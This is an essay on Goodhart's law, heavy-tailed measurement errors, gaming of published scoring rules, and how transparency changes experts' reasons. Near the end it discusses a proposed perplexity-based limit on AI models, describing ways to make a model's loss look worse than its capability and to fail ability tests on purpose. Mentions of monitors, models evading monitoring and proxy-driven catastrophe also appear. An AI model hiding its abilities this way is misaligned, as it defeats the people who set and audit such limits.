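To clear any bar, a poor candidate needs an error one point larger than a good candidate does. With normal errors, that extra point becomes harder to get as the bar rises, so a higher bar screens out poor candidates more effectively. With exponential errors, the extra point always cuts a candidate's chances by the same factor, about 2.7, so once the bar is at 1, raising it further doesn't change the proportion of poor candidates among those who clear it. With power-law errors, the extra point matters very little once the bar is high enough, because an error of at least 99 is very likely to exceed 100. The top of the ranking then fills with people who had enormous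 errors, and nearly half of them are poor candidates.

### Benign, weak and strong cases

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves results of this kind for several combinations of true values and errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) sets them out as three regimes. The regime depends mainly on how heavy the tail of the errors is compared with the tail of the true values.

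In the benign case, the errors have a thinner tail than the true goal, and harder selection keeps improving the true goal. If both also follow power laws, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the correlation between the measure and the goal among the selected candidates approaches 1, because a candidate with an extremely high score is then usually extremely good. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) uses "benign" slightly differently, for cases like the thousand researchers, where quality and error are both normally distributed. In those cases the correlation fades as selection gets harder, but the expected quality of the selected candidates keeps rising.

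In the weak case, the errors have a heavier tail than the true values, but only heavy enough to stop further selection from helping. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example, the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors are exponentially distributed. If the average error is 0.1, the expected true value of the selected candidates rises to about 0.9 and stays there however strict the selection becomes.

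The strong case, in which selection helps at first and then does harm, requires errors with a much heavier tail than the true values, such as a power law when the true values have an upper limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate an example in which the errors vary only 1/256 as much as the true values, so the measure's correlation with the true value is above 0.9999 across all candidates. Under extreme selection, the expected true value still falls sharply to what a random choice would give.

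El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that it can be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between the measure and the true value. That fraction is about half for a correlation of 0.9, and 14 percent for 0.99. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. Hardly any measure of a person or an institution comes near that, so if the warning applied generally, almost every competitive exam would be too selective. But the warning depends on heavy-tailed errors and on true values that cannot be very large. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave the true values a power law too, though with a thinner tail than the errors, the harm appeared only when they selected about one candidate in four million.

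The damage is also limited when errors are independent of quality. A better candidate always needs a smaller error to clear the bar, so the selected group can't be worse on average than the whole pool. This is why the last column of the table falls towards 50 percent and never below it. Kwa and colleagues prove that for a broad class of heavy-tailed errors, expected value returns to the average, so selection achieves nothing. They call this result "catastrophic Goodhart".

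Outcomes can be worse if the errors depend on quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which errors average zero and have the same variance for every candidate, but the errors for worse candidates have heavier tails. As selection becomes stricter, the expected true value of the chosen candidates falls without limit. Something similar could happen in medicine if the worst remedies had the most erratic trials, because the most impressive results would then tend to come from those remedies.

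El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate this more concretely by simulating a recommendation program. The simulated user's tastes drift towards whatever the program has already shown, but the measure underestimates this drift because it gives the user's original taste ten times too much weight. Across 100,000 randomly drawn versions of the program, measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a true score of only 986, while the best version had a true score of 56,539. They caution that such a simple model is not compelling evidence about real platforms. It does show that the option with the highest measured score can be very poor even when the measure correlates well with true satisfaction across all the options.

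### Does every target destroy its measure?

Strathern's version of Goodhart's law is half right in the example of the thousand researchers. The correlation between quality and score is 0.71 across everyone, but only about 0.25 among the top thousandth of scorers and about 0.18 among the top millionth. Scores within these groups are so similar that they don't reflect most of the remaining differences in quality. A dean would learn little from using the score to rank a shortlist of exceptional candidates, but the score was still a good way to draw up the shortlist, and a stricter cut-off would have produced a better one. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that with normal distributions, a stricter cut-off still improves the shortlist when quality and error are related, provided that quality varies more than error does.

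Companies that run A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users, can even benefit from noisier measurements. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) cites a 2020 result by Azevedo and colleagues that a company with a limited number of users should test many ideas on small samples, rather than a few on large ones, if the true value of new ideas has a heavy tail. Small samples produce larger errors, but the rare excellent idea is so much better than the rest that it stands out anyway.

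Some writers on the dangers of AI accept that proxies can help, at least up to a point. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that Manheim and Garrabrant's mechanisms do not imply that every proxy becomes harmful, or that stronger optimization always makes things worse. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a far more pessimistic result. Its main theorem is that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy will cause a catastrophe, unless the designers put an astronomical amount of information into the proxy. But it also proves that, under certain conditions, an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can use a suitable proxy to do better than people do at present.

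It is therefore false that every target destroys its measure, but finding out whether a particular target does requires knowing about the tails. The university can see its candidates' scores but not their true quality, so it can't see the errors either. It could learn the typical error by carefully checking a few dozen ordinary candidates, but it would learn almost nothing about the one-in-a-million error that matters among the top scorers.

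Maier and colleagues argue that the strong case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI systems because errors can grow along any of the many features that a measure omits, much as in the theorem about limited resources. This is a good reason to suspect heavy tails, but it does not establish that they exist, and ignorance about the tails is equally compatible with the benign case. The little evidence available is of mixed kinds and fairly weak. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are programs that predict how people would rate an AI system's answers. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests but does not prove that the errors are too.

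In medicine, the true values may have the heavy tail. A reader commented under Neyman's essay that more than 20,000 effects from the Cochrane database of medical trials, each measured relative to its own margin of error, closely fit a distribution with very heavy tails. If the comment is right, doctors should discount modest results heavily but enormous ones hardly at all.

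## How publishing the rule makes it easier to game

The thousand researchers in the university's search could not try to raise their scores, because they did not know they were being scored. But a dean who announces a target of three papers a year tells lecturers exactly what to work on. Computer scientists study this situation as *strategic classification*, a name that comes from the title of a 2015 paper by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues.

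Hardt and colleagues' first example is a school that uses a computer program to choose its pupils. Studies have found that children whose parents own many books do better at school, so the number of books at home should help the program predict which applicants will do well. But books are fairly cheap, and parents who learn that the school counts them can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. Hardt and colleagues consider this gaming, although the parents have neither lied nor broken a rule.

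### Announce, respond, apply

The model has two players, the Jury and the Contestant. The Jury first publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The Contestant, who knows the rule, can then pay to change the features it uses. Finally, the Jury applies the rule to the changed features. The Contestant wants to be accepted without spending too much, while the Jury wants its decisions to fit what people were like before they changed anything. Because the Jury moves first, it can work out how people will respond to each possible rule and choose accordingly.

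Suppose a college wants to admit everyone whose true quality is at least 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. It sees only a test score, which equals true quality plus any points the applicant adds by faking. A place is worth 1 to every applicant and each point of faking is a loss of 0.5, so nobody will fake more than 2 points. If the college announces a pass mark of 5, everyone whose true quality is at least 3 passes (assuming that an applicant at exactly 3, who only breaks even, chooses to fake). The college can correct for this by raising the mark to 7.

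| True quality | Result with a mark of 5 | Spent on faking | Result with a mark of 7 | Spent on faking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | fails | 0 | fails | 0 |
| 3 | passes | 1 | fails | 0 |
| 4 | passes | 0.5 | fails | 0 |
| 5 | passes | 0 | passes | 1 |
| 6 | passes | 0 | passes | 0.5 |
| 7 | passes | 0 | passes | 0 |

With the higher mark, the college admits exactly the people it wanted. An applicant of quality 4 would have to fake 3 points, which costs more than the place is worth, so he doesn't try. But an applicant of quality 5 now spends as much on faking as the place is worth, and one of quality 6 who refuses to fake is rejected. If the applicants' qualities are spread evenly over the scale, they spend the same total on faking under either mark, but the higher mark moves the expense from people who should fail to people who should pass. In the model, the Jury's payoff doesn't include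 this expense and depends only on how many of its decisions are correct.

The correction also depends on faking being equally hard for everyone. Suppose that it is easier for half of the applicants, who can add 2.5 points, than for the other half, who can add only 1. A mark of 7.5 keeps out unqualified applicants from the first group, but it also rejects people in the second group whose true quality is between 5 and 6.5. A mark of 6 admits everyone who is qualified, but it also admits people in the first group whose true quality is as low as 3.5. No single mark is right for both groups, and the college can't set two marks unless it can tell which group each applicant belongs to.

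In the simple version of the example, the college only had to move one number. Hardt and colleagues prove that a program can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule for a whole family of such cases, which they call separable. Roughly, each state in these cases has its own price, and people who move up pay the difference, as when a household with 50 books buys 50 more. Without that restriction, the easiest way to gain acceptance may differ greatly from person to person. Finding even an approximately optimal rule is then NP-hard, which means that computer scientists expect no efficient method to exist. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no efficient method can always find even a locally best rule, one that no small change would improve, unless two classes of problem that most researchers believe to be different are the same.

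A designer who anticipates gaming can still do better than one who ignores it. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough estimate of how much a spammer loses by changing a message. For example, a spammer who removes the link from a message no longer has a reason to send it. Their rule classified more accurately than a standard one even when there was only a little gaming and their estimate of the spammer's loss was well off. The gaming was simulated, though, so the test doesn't show how actual spammers would have responded.

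### Faking and real improvement

The Jury compares its decisions with what applicants were like at the start, so every change counts as faking in the model. That assumption fits an attic full of unread books, but not an applicant who reads them. It also leaves out rules that are published to encourage real change, such as a college syllabus.

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) examines when a rule can lead people to make the kind of effort its designer wants. In the paper's model, people can spend effort in several ways, each of which raises some of the measured features. The designer cannot see the effort, so it rewards the features instead.

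Suppose a teacher grades pupils on a test and on homework. An hour of study adds 1 point to each. An hour of copying from a friend adds 3 points to homework and nothing to the test. If a test point is worth *a* and a homework point is worth *b*, an hour of study earns *a* + *b* and an hour of copying earns 3*b*. So if the teacher makes *a* more than twice *b*, she can publish the weights and pupils who want high grades will study.

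Pupils might also memorize old test questions, which adds 2 test points an hour and teaches them nothing. Memorizing earns 2*a*, so study beats it only if *b* is greater than *a*. But study beats copying only if *a* is more than twice *b*, and the teacher cannot meet both conditions. By memorizing for thirty minutes and copying for twenty, a pupil can earn as much as from an hour of study and have ten minutes left over. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, in general, if people can get better features by shifting effort from what the designer wants to something else, no rule that rewards those features will get the intended effort. Where no such shift exists, a simple weighted sum of the features is enough.

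The teacher's problem differs from that of the school in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, which could not measure part of what it wanted. Studying raises both of her measures, but pupils have an easier way to raise them. Keeping the weights secret wouldn't help her much, because memorizing and copying together raise the score more than the same effort spent studying, whatever the weights are. She would do better to write new test questions each year, which would make memorizing less useful without reducing the value of study.

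In both models, people are assumed to understand the rule and the consequences of their own actions. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) drops this assumption because a rule may be too complex to follow, a company may keep it private, and people may be wrong about which actions change which features. A designer who wants real improvement then has a reason to explain more, since people who misunderstand the rule can't respond to it as intended.

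### Paying Kenyans to look rich to an app

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) measured what happens when people learn the rule. Their field experiment imitated the phone apps that lend money in Kenya, where 27 percent of adults had such a loan outstanding at the time. These apps calculate a credit score from how a person uses their phone, and borrowers have learned to do things that raise their borrowing limit. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so they paid people for appearing to have certain characteristics.

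Researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that logged calls, texts, location, battery use and much else for about sixteen weeks. It did not record the content of messages. The researchers also learned each participant's income from a survey. Every Wednesday the app offered a new challenge. In some weeks it paid a small sum and set no task, which showed how people normally behaved. In other weeks it paid for one simple action, such as 3 shillings for each text sent.

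These simple challenges showed what was easy to fake. For each US cent that the app offered per text, people sent about 25 more texts a week, but a cent for each person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only half a person. Incoming calls and texts were harder to change than outgoing ones, and the variability of call lengths was harder to change than the average. Somebody at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times as easy to change their behaviour as somebody at the 10th, so it is plausible that the two groups of college applicants would differ in how hard they find gaming.

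In the final stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it classified the participant as, say, a high earner. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of two rules. The standard rule used the three features that best predicted income in the ordinary weeks. It paid 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and 0.065 cents for each incoming text, and it deducted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text. The robust rule took into account the measured difficulty of faking each feature. It kept most of the weight on calls, cut the deduction for outgoing texts to 0.107 cents, and replaced incoming texts with evening texts. The researchers also randomized who saw the rule. Some people knew only the prize, while others saw the exact weights and could use a calculator in the app to work out how much a change in their behaviour would earn them.

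People who didn't know the rule mostly guessed wrong. Compared with ordinary weeks, they made about 7 fewer calls and sent 14 more texts, both of which counted against them. People who saw the rule made about 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts, both of which it rewarded. The pattern makes sense, but none of the four estimates is more than about 1.3 times its standard error, so each could easily be due to chance.

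The effect on accuracy was clearer. The table gives the typical error in dollars, with large errors weighted more heavily. The average payment was around $3. The last two columns combine the challenges for income, intelligence and overall phone activity.

| Rule | Income, rule hidden | Income, rule shown | All three, rule hidden | All three, rule shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.24 | 3.87 | 4.00 | 4.93 |
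| Robust | 3.23 | 3.66 | 3.80 | 4.31 |

Showing people the standard rule raised its error by 23 percent across the three challenges. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that transparency raises error by at most about 8 percent, from $4.00 to $4.31, if the designer switches to the robust rule when disclosing. That limit seems too low, because the robust rule did better than the standard one even when hidden. If a designer already used the robust rule and then published it, the error would rise from $3.80 to $4.31, or about 13 percent.

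The experiment is the best direct measurement of how much worse a rule performs once it is disclosed, but its percentages are a weaker guide to lending than they appear. Each figure for a hidden or visible rule across the three challenges rests on only 216 to 252 weekly observations. Phone use was also a very poor guide to income. The three-feature rule explained about 2 percent of the differences between people, so most of the error was there before anyone gamed the rule. The prize was small, and participants had only weeks to find tricks, while borrowers have years. The researchers tried to make up for the short time by asking focus groups for the best ways to change each behaviour and sharing these with every participant.

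Larger stakes can bring much larger distortions. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study of a Colombian welfare programme by Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover. After local officials learned the eligibility formula, manipulation reached the equivalent of 7 percent of the national health and social security budget. Björkegren and colleagues also describe a census that merely added a question about flat-screen televisions. On a later survey, 16 percent fewer people reported owning one.

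Manipulation can even make a rule more accurate. If the applicants a lender wants can change some behaviour much more easily than the ones it doesn't want, the change helps the lender tell them apart. Economists have long explained part of the value of a degree this way, since able students can get one more easily.

### The case for keeping rules secret

Companies that score people often argue that disclosing the rule would ruin the score. Björkegren and colleagues use the term "industry approach" for the usual practice of hiding the rule and re-estimating it from time to time as people learn to game it. In their simulations, this approach could work badly, settle very slowly or never settle.

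Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer give a better argument for secrecy in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018). Like Holmstrom and Milgrom, they study a worker with two tasks, but in their model the employer can measure both. The problem is that only the worker knows which task he finds easier.

Suppose a school wants progress in both maths and reading. A teacher has ten hours, and an hour produces 1 unit of progress in maths or 0.9 units in reading. If the school announces that it will pay 1 for each unit in either subject, he spends all ten hours on maths and earns 10. The school could instead announce that it has secretly tossed a coin to choose one subject and will pay 2 for each unit in that subject and nothing for the other. Ten hours of maths still earns 10 on average, but half the time it earns nothing. A teacher who hates risk will teach some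 of each. If the bonus is his whole income and his satisfaction rises with its logarithm, he will split his hours evenly and earn 10 or 9, depending on the coin.

Secrecy works here only because the teacher dislikes risk. A teacher who cared only about his average pay would stay with maths, since an even split earns 9.5 on average. A teacher who dislikes risk may also want higher pay to accept the uncertainty, and the school has to weigh the extra pay against the more balanced teaching. Ederer, Holden and Meyer find that hiding the weights is more likely to be worthwhile when the employer badly needs both tasks done, when the worker only slightly prefers one of them, and when the worker strongly dislikes risk.

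The school in this example doesn't hide much. Teachers know which subjects might count and how the school will choose, and they can check afterwards that it followed that method. Most examinations work the same way, with a public syllabus and secret questions. The argument therefore supports some uncertainty about the weights, but does little to justify a lender who won't tell applicants what the score is based on.

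### The case for disclosure

Hardt and colleagues object that a secret rule can leak, and that outsiders can often work it out by watching who is accepted. After a leak, people with the right contacts can game the rule while everyone else is still guessing.

Hiding a rule can make its decisions worse, even if the secret never leaks. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the *price of opacity* as the extra error that a rule designed to withstand gaming makes when it is hidden rather than public. The paper gives a condition under which this price is positive. When that condition holds, a designer who wants accuracy should publish the rule.

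A rule that allows for gaming goes wrong when people don't know enough to game it as the designer expected. The college raised its mark to 7 because it expected applicants of quality 5 and 6 to fake the missing points. Suppose it keeps the new mark secret and everyone believes it is still 5. Applicants between 3 and 5 fake their way up to 5 and fail. Those between 5 and 7 see no need to fake, so they fail too. If qualities are evenly spread, the college rejects two fifths of the people it wanted.

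This did not happen in Kenya, where the robust rule did better when hidden than when shown, so the price of opacity was negative. The robust rule changed the weights only moderately, and people who couldn't see them behaved much as usual, whereas the college's applicants were confident about the wrong mark. Ghalme and colleagues show that secrecy can reduce accuracy, but how often it does so in practice depends on what people believe about rules they can't see.

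Besides accuracy, another reason to publish a rule is to let people challenge decisions based on it. Someone who is refused a loan can't point out a mistake, or show that the rule is unfair, without knowing which factors it uses. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions about them, but courts and companies can interpret that phrase broadly or narrowly.

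The EU's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, applies a similar idea to recommender systems, which choose what people see online. Platforms must describe the main parameters of these systems in plain language in their terms and conditions, along with any options users have to change them. They must name the most important criteria and explain why some matter more than others, but they needn't publish code or numerical weights. Regulators can require the largest platforms to explain the systems' design and testing in more detail. The public description is rough enough to be of limited use for gaming, but it is also of limited use to critics, since a platform can truthfully call replies "important" whether they count twice as much as a like or fifty times as much.

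### X opens part of its code

Twitter, now X, went much further on 31 March 2023, when it published a large part of the source code that chooses posts for its "For You" feed. Anyone could read how the system gathered, ranked and filtered posts. The accompanying notes listed the weights it gave to predicted actions, including a far higher one for a reply than for a like. The company withheld the trained ranking models, the data used to train them, the code for advertisements, and anything it thought would help people get round its defences against abuse.

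Within hours, readers found labels in the code that recorded whether a post's author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk, the company's owner. Engineers said they used the labels only to compile statistics, and the company soon removed them. A general description of the main parameters would probably not have revealed the labels.

A published copy is useful only while it matches the system in use, and outsiders had no reliable way to check this. The public code went for long periods with few changes while X kept altering the feed. In January 2026 X published code for a largely new system, built on technology from Musk's AI company xAI. This code showed which predicted actions the ranking used but, unlike the 2023 release, left out their numerical weights.

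There is little good evidence about whether disclosure changed what people posted. Marketing advisers quickly turned the 2023 weights into tips, such as asking questions to attract replies and answering everyone who responds. This shows that people read the rule and thought it worth acting on, but it doesn't show whether many users followed the advice or whether it worked. Twitter released the code to everyone at once, so there was no comparison group without it. Twitter was also promoting paying subscribers' posts at the time, and it had ended free access to the data researchers would have used to study the effect. Many users had also learned long before the release that provocative questions attract replies.

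### A published limit on AI

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI developers use *perplexity* to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Those developers would have ample opportunity to study the rule. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers meaning better predictions. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it gives a probability to every possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its *loss* is the average of −ln p over a large body of text, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were guessing at random among four options.

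With the essay, OpenAI released its own models' losses, which are logarithms of perplexity. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.7. He wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI, for instance with a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out. He did not say where the first limit should be. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the idea and called the essay the most important thing the company had published in a while.

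Lecturers want their count to look high, but a limit would give a developer near it a reason to make its model look worse at predicting text than it is. Looking worse can be effortless, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's case of a school that penalizes high scores. In the college example, raising the mark worked only because faking took effort. If faking took no effort, everyone could get to the right side of the mark wherever the college put it.

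Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls the proposal a valuable contribution and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve in return, but finds three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. One is that loss is easy to game. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, Kaplan argues that a company could change its training methods so that the loss figure gets worse while the model stays just as capable, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing.

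*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A company could probably build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z. Because −ln p grows without limit as p approaches zero, a single Z in the test text would make the model's perplexity infinite.

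A less conspicuous trick is to add a meaningless symbol to the model's vocabulary and train the model to give it a 9.5 percent chance at every step. This reduces each real token's probability to 0.905 times its former value, which adds 0.1 to the loss. If OpenAI's figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, that would undo a large part of the progress since GPT-3.5. The company could then restore the original probabilities by blocking the symbol whenever anyone used the model. An auditor would catch this by reading the training code, but not from the loss alone.

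Larsen and colleagues agree that a limit would need competent auditors to read the code and data, and perhaps to retrain a model briefly to reveal abilities a company had hidden. They doubt that auditors could always tell what counts as gaming. A company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to change how it divides text into tokens, and either could alter the figure.

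Companies' figures already differ for innocent reasons of this kind. David Manheim, in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026), points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100, the one that splits it into 125 tokens has a loss of 0.8 per token and the one that splits it into 200 has a loss of 0.5. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could avoid most such differences by testing every company's models on the same texts.

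Kaplan's other two objections would apply even if nobody cheated. Loss measures only *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text. It doesn't measure what the model gains afterwards from *reinforcement learning*, in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. The figures Kaplan uses come from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI's models GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index of general ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores 137, below both o1 and o3. A limit on loss alone could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

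The remaining objection is another case of the multitask problem. If companies agree to limit pretraining, they will probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of training environments contributed to recent incidents.

The figures for GPT-4.5 and o3 are strong evidence that loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable, and they date from before anyone had a reason to distort them. No limit exists yet, so the charge of gaming is a prediction, but it is well founded because the tricks are so easy. Pachocki anticipated part of the criticism. He proposed using other measurements as well as perplexity, and Larsen and colleagues note that he also listed as problems the difficulty of comparing companies and the omission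 of progress outside pretraining.

Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, even unamended, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They expect people to notice blatant gaming and think companies could amend the standard as problems appear. Kaplan would add a measure of ability taken after all training is complete, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A company could lower some of these figures too, for instance by training a model to fail the questions in the ability index. Keeping the limit secret would help little, because developers can't promise to respect a limit they don't know. Faisal reports that Kaplan also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies, where they could check the figures on models that nobody else can use.

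## How public scores change people's reasons and wants

Parents who fill an attic with unread books to satisfy a school's published rule still want what they wanted before, which is a place for their child. But a public score can also change people who have no wish to cheat. A lecturer who has to explain her work to the dean may begin to act on different reasons, choosing questions whose importance a dean can see. After some years, what she wants may change too, and she may simply want a longer list of publications.

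### Reasons an outsider can follow

In her BBC Reith Lectures of 2002, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that transparency can undermine the trust it is supposed to build. She said that people who know the public will see whatever they write "may massage the truth", and that head teachers and employers may write references so bland that readers learn nothing from them. Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, argues that O'Neill underestimated the harm. In O'Neill's account, experts go on doing what they think best and change only what they tell the public. Nguyen thinks that having to explain themselves to the public can also change what experts do.

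His argument is about experts who must justify their work to the general public, or to officials with no training in the subject. Such people can't follow many of an expert's actual reasons. Some are too technical, like a statistician's grounds for distrusting a result. Others are hard to put into words. An experienced paediatrician can tell at a glance that a baby needs urgent attention, from its colour, movement and eye contact, without applying a rule she could write down. Experts who must still give reasons that outsiders can assess have to find different ones.

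Nguyen illustrates the possible responses with the National Endowment for the Arts, the US agency that funds artists. Critics in Congress suspected it of favouritism and complained that plays it had funded did badly at the box office. It takes expertise to judge whether a play is original, and an outsider can't easily tell an honest expert judgement from a favour to a friend, but anyone can read ticket sales. An official under this pressure might fund the plays she admires and invent a commercial case for them, which is the deception O'Neill described. That is difficult when sales figures are public. She might instead consider only plays that should sell reasonably well, and choose the best of those by her own standards. Or she might start to choose plays because they will sell, and so stop using what she knows about theatre.

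Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995) gives a historical example. For more than a century, the US Army Corps of Engineers weighed the merits of its projects in words, without formal cost-benefit analysis. When members of Congress began to accuse it of favouring some districts over others, it produced cost-benefit figures to defend itself. According to Nguyen, the engineers later came to use these figures as their main guide. This is fairly good evidence that oversight changed the engineers' reasons, but it doesn't show that their dams got worse, and the dams may have improved if the accusations of favouritism were true.

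Charity Navigator, which rates American charities for donors, is better evidence of harm. For years it rated charities mainly on how little they spent on their own staff and administration. Charities competed for donations by cutting these costs, and many people who work in the field say the cuts made charities less effective. Nguyen admits that he used the rating for years. It looked sensible to him because he knew almost nothing about running a charity.

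Jan Kulveit, who works on AI safety, compares the demand for explicit reasons to asking AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, to explain its moves. AlphaGo searched through possible sequences of moves, which any Go player can follow, and used a neural network trained on a huge number of games to estimate how promising a position was. The network's estimate came with no argument that a person could check. Programmers could easily have made AlphaGo display a few sequences that agreed with the network as an explanation. A human player might have found them convincing and still have learned very little about why the program chose the move.

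Kulveit thinks people often do something similar: they reach a conclusion by trained intuition and then construct an argument for it. In one of his examples, a woman senses that a popular system for organizing tasks won't help a particular person. When a friend presses her for reasons, she mentions some research she has read about on Twitter. The friend points out that the studies are weak, and she gives up her doubt. She does so even though it came from meeting about a hundred similar people on courses, not from the studies.

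He suggests that she describe the experience behind her feeling and how often such feelings have proved right, instead of inventing an argument. He also thinks society would gain from somewhat more transparent reasoning, and objects mainly to making it a strict norm. His suggestion works best where people can track how often a judgment proves right. People had reason to trust AlphaGo's network because it had helped to win games, whereas an arts official who believes she can recognize a great play may have no comparable record.

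### When oversight is worth its cost

Experts who don't want to answer questions could use any of these arguments as an excuse. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher, wanted the public to watch officials closely because he assumed they would be tempted to abuse their power. Nguyen accepts that transparency exposes corruption, bias and incompetence, and he doesn't want to abolish it. Expertise and favouritism both rely on unexplained judgement, and outsiders can't easily tell them apart, so a rule strict enough to stop favouritism will also restrict expertise. Nguyen thinks close oversight is justified when the stakes are high and corruption is likely.

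The harm oversight does also depends on how easily outsiders can recognize success. People who know nothing about engineering can see whether a bridge has fallen down, so they can hold its builders to that standard without distorting the work. They can't judge as easily whether a philosophy department has made its students more curious. In other cases the experts lack some of the relevant knowledge. A doctor knows what a treatment will probably do, but the patient knows better which risks are worth taking. Programmers who write software to predict whether offenders will commit more crimes have no special knowledge of fairness, and Nguyen regards transparency as particularly justified in their case.

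A university could ask philosophers from elsewhere, who would understand the work, to read its students' essays. This would reassure somebody who trusts philosophers in general but worries about one department. A state legislator who suspects that the whole subject is worthless would still ask for graduation rates and salaries. Expert inspectors also need oversight, because they may become too friendly with the people they inspect.

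Part of the disagreement comes from the word *transparency*, which people use for several demands. Metzen, in *Trust in Scientific Expertise and the Varying Demands of Value Transparency* (2025), separates three. *Mere transparency* only requires experts to make information available, as the British government did when it released the minutes of its scientific advisers' meetings on COVID-19. *Publicity* requires them to explain the information so that the audience can understand and assess it. *Accountability* lets the audience respond, either with criticism that the experts must answer or with penalties. By these definitions, X's release of its source code was mere transparency, while the plain-language description that EU law requires of platforms is publicity.

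Each demand can backfire differently. A scientist who discloses a source of funding without explaining it may look biased when she isn't, and some advisers feel freer to give slanted advice once they have declared an interest. Accountability can expose experts to intimidation, as has happened to climate scientists. Metzen classes Nguyen's objection as an objection to publicity, because the distortion arises when experts have to put their reasons into terms the public can follow. An agency that only releases its records avoids much of that pressure, though it may still worry about how hostile readers will use them.

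This narrows the argument usefully, but it reveals a weakness in Nguyen's examples. Congress could cut the arts agency's budget, and donors could abandon a charity with a poor rating. The experts faced penalties as well as a demand for explanations, so the examples can't establish how much harm publicity does by itself.

### When the score becomes the goal

The arts official who picks plays for their sales may still wish she could choose differently. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) is about people who no longer feel that conflict. It begins with a relative of Nguyen's who had planned a long European holiday with two old friends. The friends both wore Fitbits, which count steps. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily goals. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than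 art or friendship; the step count was simply clearer than anything else they cared about.

He defines *value capture* by three conditions:

1. An agent has values that are rich, subtle or not yet fully formed.
2. The agent's surroundings, often an institution, offer an explicit version of some value, usually one that is simplified, standardized or expressed as a number.
3. The agent adopts that version unchanged, and it comes to dominate the agent's reasoning in that part of life.

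The agent can be a group, such as a department that agrees it cares most about curiosity but makes its daily decisions by student evaluation scores. *Automated Influence and Value Collapse* (White, 2024) quotes an earlier version of the definition, from Nguyen's 2020 work, which ended with the condition that "our lives get worse". The later version drops this condition, so capture is no longer harmful by definition, and anyone who objects to it has to show what the harm is.

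Someone can use a score heavily without being captured by it. Suppose a man wants to feel better in his body but finds this too vague to act on each morning, so he aims for a number of steps. After a few months he asks whether he feels better and moves more easily. If not, he changes the target or drops it. Nguyen calls this the controlled use of a proxy. The man may think about steps all day, but he still judges the count by what he wanted from it. David Manheim did much the same on Twitter when he noticed that the screenshots that raised his engagement were losing him readers. A student can likewise use law school rankings to find a school that will give her influence as an immigration lawyer, and still turn down the highest-ranked school that accepts her.

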